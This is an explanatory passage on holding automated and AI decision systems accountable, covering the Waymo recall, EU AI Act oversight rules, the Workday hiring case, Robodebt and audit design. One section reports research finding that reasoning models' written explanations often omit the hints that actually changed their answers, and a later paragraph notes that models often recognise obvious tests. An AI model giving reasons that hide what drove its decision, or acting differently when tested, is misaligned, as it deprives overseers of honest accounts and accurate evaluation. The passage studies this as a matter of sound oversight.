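If every earlier version of the software has the same fault, the developer has to write a fix, which may not work. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, faced this problem with school buses. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times. At least five of these incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated the software to solve the problem.

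In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update, which the company said the cars had already received by 17 November. The district continued to report violations after that date and after the recall. By January 2026 its count had passed 20, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, had opened an inquiry.

The district's count shows that the update did not eliminate the fault. To tell whether the update reduced it, we would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the change. The count is still more informative than the same number of tickets for human drivers. If one driver passes a stopped school bus after a training course, the course may have worked for everyone else. All the recalled cars received the same update, so a violation by any one of them was a reason to doubt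 the software in the other 3,066.

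## Who answers for the errors, and how they are overseen

Waymo had to answer for its cars' violations because it both writes the software and runs the cars. Decisions about people usually involve more parties. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, an employer or agency buys the product, and an official signs the decision.

Institutions hold human decision-makers accountable for their errors in several ways, each based on an assumption about those errors that may not hold for a model's.

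| Device | Assumption about errors | How a model can break it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasons | The reasons reveal what drove the decision | The model writes plausible reasons that leave out the deciding factor |
| Appeal | The loser can spot an error, and the next decision-maker won't repeat it | The loser doesn't know that a model was involved, or the reviewer relies on the same model |
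| Discipline | The person who erred can learn, or make way for someone better | The official who signed didn't make the error, and punishing her doesn't change the model's weights |
| Liability | Someone could have foreseen and prevented the harm | Developer, vendor and user each control only part of the decision |

### A person who can override

The European Union's AI Act relies heavily on human supervisors. Its oversight rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in recruitment, public benefits and courts. Developers must design each system so that its supervisors can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such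 as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. They argue that the Act makes the wrong party responsible for addressing it. The developer has to make awareness of the bias possible, but much of the bias comes from working conditions, such as time pressure, that the institution using the system controls. They also question whether awareness is enough, and training in AI did not fully protect the Pakistani doctors from flawed recommendations.

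The wording also addresses only the risk of accepting bad advice, but the Kenyan officers and the dermatologists rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. A supervisor who learns only to distrust the machine may reject more of its correct answers.

For systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two people to confirm each match separately, although governments can waive this for policing and border control. Two checks help most if the checkers make different mistakes. If each checker wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept 1 per cent of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when both see the same lookalike, both will accept 5.5 per cent.

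In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show by experiment that its proposed oversight works, and submit both claims to public review. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains that too many people see oversight as a "panacea".

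One reply is that the Act doesn't depend on supervisors alone. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection against risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. Another reply is that a supervisor who catches few errors may still be useful, because an applicant with an unusual case needs someone with the authority to listen. Some supervisors also do catch errors. About a tenth of the American judges in the bail research improved on the risk score.

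These replies justify keeping a person involved, but they don't provide the evidence Green demands. Most agencies would struggle to collect it from ordinary work. If a model is wrong in one claim in 200 and an official reviews 40 a day, about one error a week reaches her, so months may pass before anybody can tell whether she is paying attention. An agency could find out sooner by planting errors. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose machines occasionally insert the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a harmless bag.

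Without such tests, the supervisor may serve mainly as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, where the public blamed operators who had only partial control of an automated system.

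A death in Arizona supports her argument but also shows its limits. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian whom its software had failed to classify correctly, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's inattention had caused the crash, but also criticised Uber for doing too little to prevent inattention, which is common in people who watch a machine that rarely fails.

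### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Courts and agencies give reasons so that people who lose can challenge the decision. The war-crimes appeal showed that judges' reasons can omit what swayed them, and psychologists have known for decades that people are poor at explaining their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a test in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. No one gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices with a plausible theory, much as an onlooker would.

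Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did something similar with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave the models exam questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude's did in 25 per cent of cases and R1's in 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not a sign that it was honest.

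Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found the problem without planting hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, they asked models questions such as whether one thing is larger than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Sometimes a model answered "yes" both times and produced an argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

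METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, objected in August 2025 that a model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR used hints that took several steps to work out, the models' reasoning nearly always revealed them. All the models in these three studies are now out of date, but the difference between simple and complex hints probably still matters. Written reasoning is better evidence of how a model did a long benefit calculation, which it needs to work through in writing, than of a slight preference for one applicant, which takes no working out. Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning, for instance, never mentioned the race or sex that had changed its decisions on résumés.

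The reasons a model gives for a decision are no more trustworthy than a person's, so it is better to test the decision directly. An auditor can delete the sympathetic facts from a defendant's file and run the model thirty times to see whether its decision changes. The same test is impossible with a judge, who can't forget that the defendant was likeable and decide again.

### Reasons that a judge did not write

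Writing out the reasons for a decision can also show a judge that an argument doesn't work, and a judge who leaves the writing to a model loses that check. *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) cites a study of a court in Shenzhen where judges first decide who should win and then have a model write the justification. The model always argues for the side the judge chose, so the judge has little reason to look for mistakes in the draft.

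Two American federal judges had to withdraw orders in 2025 that contained material invented by AI. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that one order attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and said other courts had denied motions that they had actually granted. Both judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI for drafting. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, who had demanded an explanation, they named the tools, described the junior staff's role and outlined new checks on drafts. Responsibility for the errors was legally clear, because a judge is responsible for an order whoever drafts it.

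Accountability worked here because the errors were easy to prove. Lawyers in the cases looked for the quotations and couldn't find them. If a model had described real precedents accurately but given one too much weight, the lawyers could have disagreed with the order without suspecting AI. In a 2026 survey of 112 federal judges that Ho and Martin describe, more than 60 per cent had used at least one AI tool in their work, and nearly a quarter had no official policy on AI in chambers.

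### One vendor and thousands of employers

A wrong court order affects the parties to one case, but a fault in shared software can affect applicants to thousands of employers. American courts are now considering who answers for such faults. Derek Mobley, a black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts that he was rejected every time, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

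Workday argues that employers make the decisions. But federal anti-discrimination law also covers "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed part of the case to continue on that basis. She dismissed Mobley's claim of intentional discrimination but allowed his claim of disparate impact, so he can try to show that the software puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whatever anyone intended. According to the National Law Review, Lin warned that treating software differently from human decision-makers could gut the anti-discrimination laws.

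An agent normally works under someone's control, but employers can't inspect the rules Workday's software uses to rank applicants. Chang argues that employers still have enough control because they can switch features off, override results or cancel the contract. He would exempt a vendor that stores applications without scoring them. This boundary is sensible because only a vendor that scores applicants adds its own errors to the decision.

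In May 2025 Lin let people over forty join the age discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She has not ruled on whether the software discriminates or whether Workday is liable.

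The next dispute is whether applicants can sue together, which depends on how similar the software's errors are across employers. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of people. They argue that Workday gave all its customers the same screening system, so a court can decide once for everyone whether it disadvantages a group (Duane Morris, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). Workday replied on 10 November that there is no common answer. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that two companies built the three features at issue, that each customer configures them, and that most of the 15,000 have no evidence that the software ever scored them. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

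Research on language models gives each side some support, although it didn't test Workday's software. When Karvonen and Marks added a company description to the prompt, the size of the racial gap in interview rates changed, which is consistent with Workday's argument. But the gaps always went in the same direction, which suggests a common cause that a court could examine once.

Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. That proves little, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare how often similar applicants of different ages or races advance with the features on and off. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday handed over did not include it.

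Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if Lin breaks up the age group, its members can still sue individually. Few people would think it worth suing over one lost job, and a plaintiff would struggle to prove a small statistical bias from one rejection. Experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that such lawsuits are rare because applicants often don't realise that an employer uses AI.

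### California's rules on firing by software

California has tried to solve the problem of notice, but only for people who already have a job. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act". From July 2027 it will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing someone solely on the output of an automated system. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the output and must tell the worker in writing that it used the system. The worker can then ask for a description of the personal data the system used. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

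The law doesn't cover hiring, so it would not have helped Mobley. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that did cover hiring. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that use even harmless tools.

The required human check may also be weak. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that an earlier version of SB 947 called for an "independent investigation". The final law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the information it was based on. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because his broken scanner recorded too few parcels. A reviewer who checks the scanner log will find that the program counted correctly, and will discover the fault only by asking a colleague or counting the parcels another way. The requirement also depends on what "primarily" means, since an employer can say that a manager made the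 decision and the program only contributed.

### An error that everyone could describe

Even a known and simple error can last for years if the institution doesn't want to correct it. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used a simple arithmetic rule, not AI. To look for benefit overpayments, it divided each person's annual income, taken from tax records, evenly across 26 fortnights.

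Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the second half. The rule assigned her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. The government would tell her to repay benefits she had been entitled to, unless she could prove she didn't owe the money with payslips that might be years old.

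By the measures used for models, the Robodebt error was easy to predict and correct. It was pure bias with no noise, anyone could predict whom it would affect, and a programmer could have removed it quickly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned before the launch that the scheme's income averaging did not fit the law. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, so no higher body issued a ruling that would have bound it in other cases, and it kept using the rule. It gave up averaging only in November 2019, when a test case had reached the Federal Court. The government later agreed to refund about 720 million Australian dollars.

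Appeals had corrected individual decisions but not later ones. Mullainathan was optimistic about software only if it was properly regulated, and Robodebt shows why. The agency could easily have fixed the rule, but it was counting on the money the rule brought in. A single official making the same error could not have raised hundreds of thousands of debts.

### Audits, second runs and records

Oversight works better when it matches the kind of error a system makes. Running the system a second time catches random errors, and a rule can send known kinds of difficult case to a person. Errors that recur in a kind of case nobody has identified are the hardest to catch, because the institution can find them only by comparing decisions with the truth.

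Auditors usually look for errors by checking a random sample of files. If a model gets 2 per cent of files wrong, a sample of 150 has only a 5 per cent chance of containing no errors. But if the model fails only on one kind of case that makes up 0.1 per cent of files, the same sample has an 86 per cent chance of containing none of those cases. Auditors should therefore also sample separately from unusual groups, such as applicants with foreign qualifications.

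Real files with one detail changed are probably safer test material than invented ones, since models often recognise an obvious test. Vendors might also recognise a test. Ho and Martin recall that Uber once identified police regulators and showed them a fake version of its app. They want contracts that prevent AI companies from treating judges differently from other customers. They also propose a secure system, run by the judiciary, in which judges could compare several companies' models before using any on live cases.

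Between audits, an office can choose which decisions to review by looking for disagreement between answers. It can run each file through the model twice, or through a second model, though the second may share the first one's errors. It can also have officials decide a random share of cases without seeing the model's answer. This costs more, but it gives the office a record of the model's and the officials' errors on the same cases and keeps the officials in practice.

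In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a way for people and AI to share the work of checking whether factual claims written by an AI were true. Developers need people to do this checking when they train and supervise models. An AI checker rated every claim and gave a confidence level for each rating. When the AI was confident, its rating was final, and human raters decided the rest. This combination was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

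An invented example shows how that can happen even if the AI is better overall. Suppose the AI is confident about 70 of 100 claims and gets 95 per cent of them right, but gets only 60 per cent of the other 30 right. Its overall accuracy is 84.5 per cent. If people decide those 30 instead and get 75 per cent right, the combined accuracy is 89 per cent. Having people check the other 70 helps only if they can find the few errors there. The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong, so an office would have to verify this on its own cases and repeat the check after every update.

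The researchers also gave the human raters an AI assistant, which improved their accuracy. The raters relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This suggests that many offices could change how they use AI by having the model collect the relevant documents for a doubtful claim without giving a recommendation. A model can still mislead by choosing what to collect. In one of Ho and Martin's demonstrations, Claude Fable 5 searched 88,800 public comments on a regulation and wrote a useful memo in 18 minutes, but it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search.

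Reviewing a decision requires a record of how the model reached it. The record should include the model's version and settings, the full prompt, the documents it saw and every answer it gave, including any that the official discarded. Running the model again can't replace this record, because the model may answer differently or its developer may have withdrawn that version. Nielsen and colleagues warn that ordinary chat programs show one answer at a time and hide how much the answers vary. A judge could ask several times and quote only the reply that suited her. They recommend software that runs a question many times and archives all the results.

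### A right to contest

The person affected often has information that neither the model nor the reviewer has. Robodebt's targets, for example, knew which months they had worked. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to contest many solely automated decisions and to have a human intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a company can't avoid the rule just by having an employee sign the refusal.

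The right to have a decision reviewed is useful only if people know that a model was involved and the reviewer can consider new evidence. It is also a poor way to find small biases, because a rejected applicant can't see that the software gave others a slightly better chance. Finding those biases requires counterfactual audits.

Institutions could correct more errors if they treated each successful complaint as a possible sign that the same error occurred in other cases. When an appeal shows that one underwriter misread a file, her employer learns little about the rest of the office. But if the appeal shows that a model misread a certain kind of document, an agency with complete records can find every file containing one and reopen those decisions, even where the person affected never complained. After Robodebt, the law should probably require agencies to do this, because an agency that can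 find all its mistakes may still prefer to correct only the ones that reach a tribunal.
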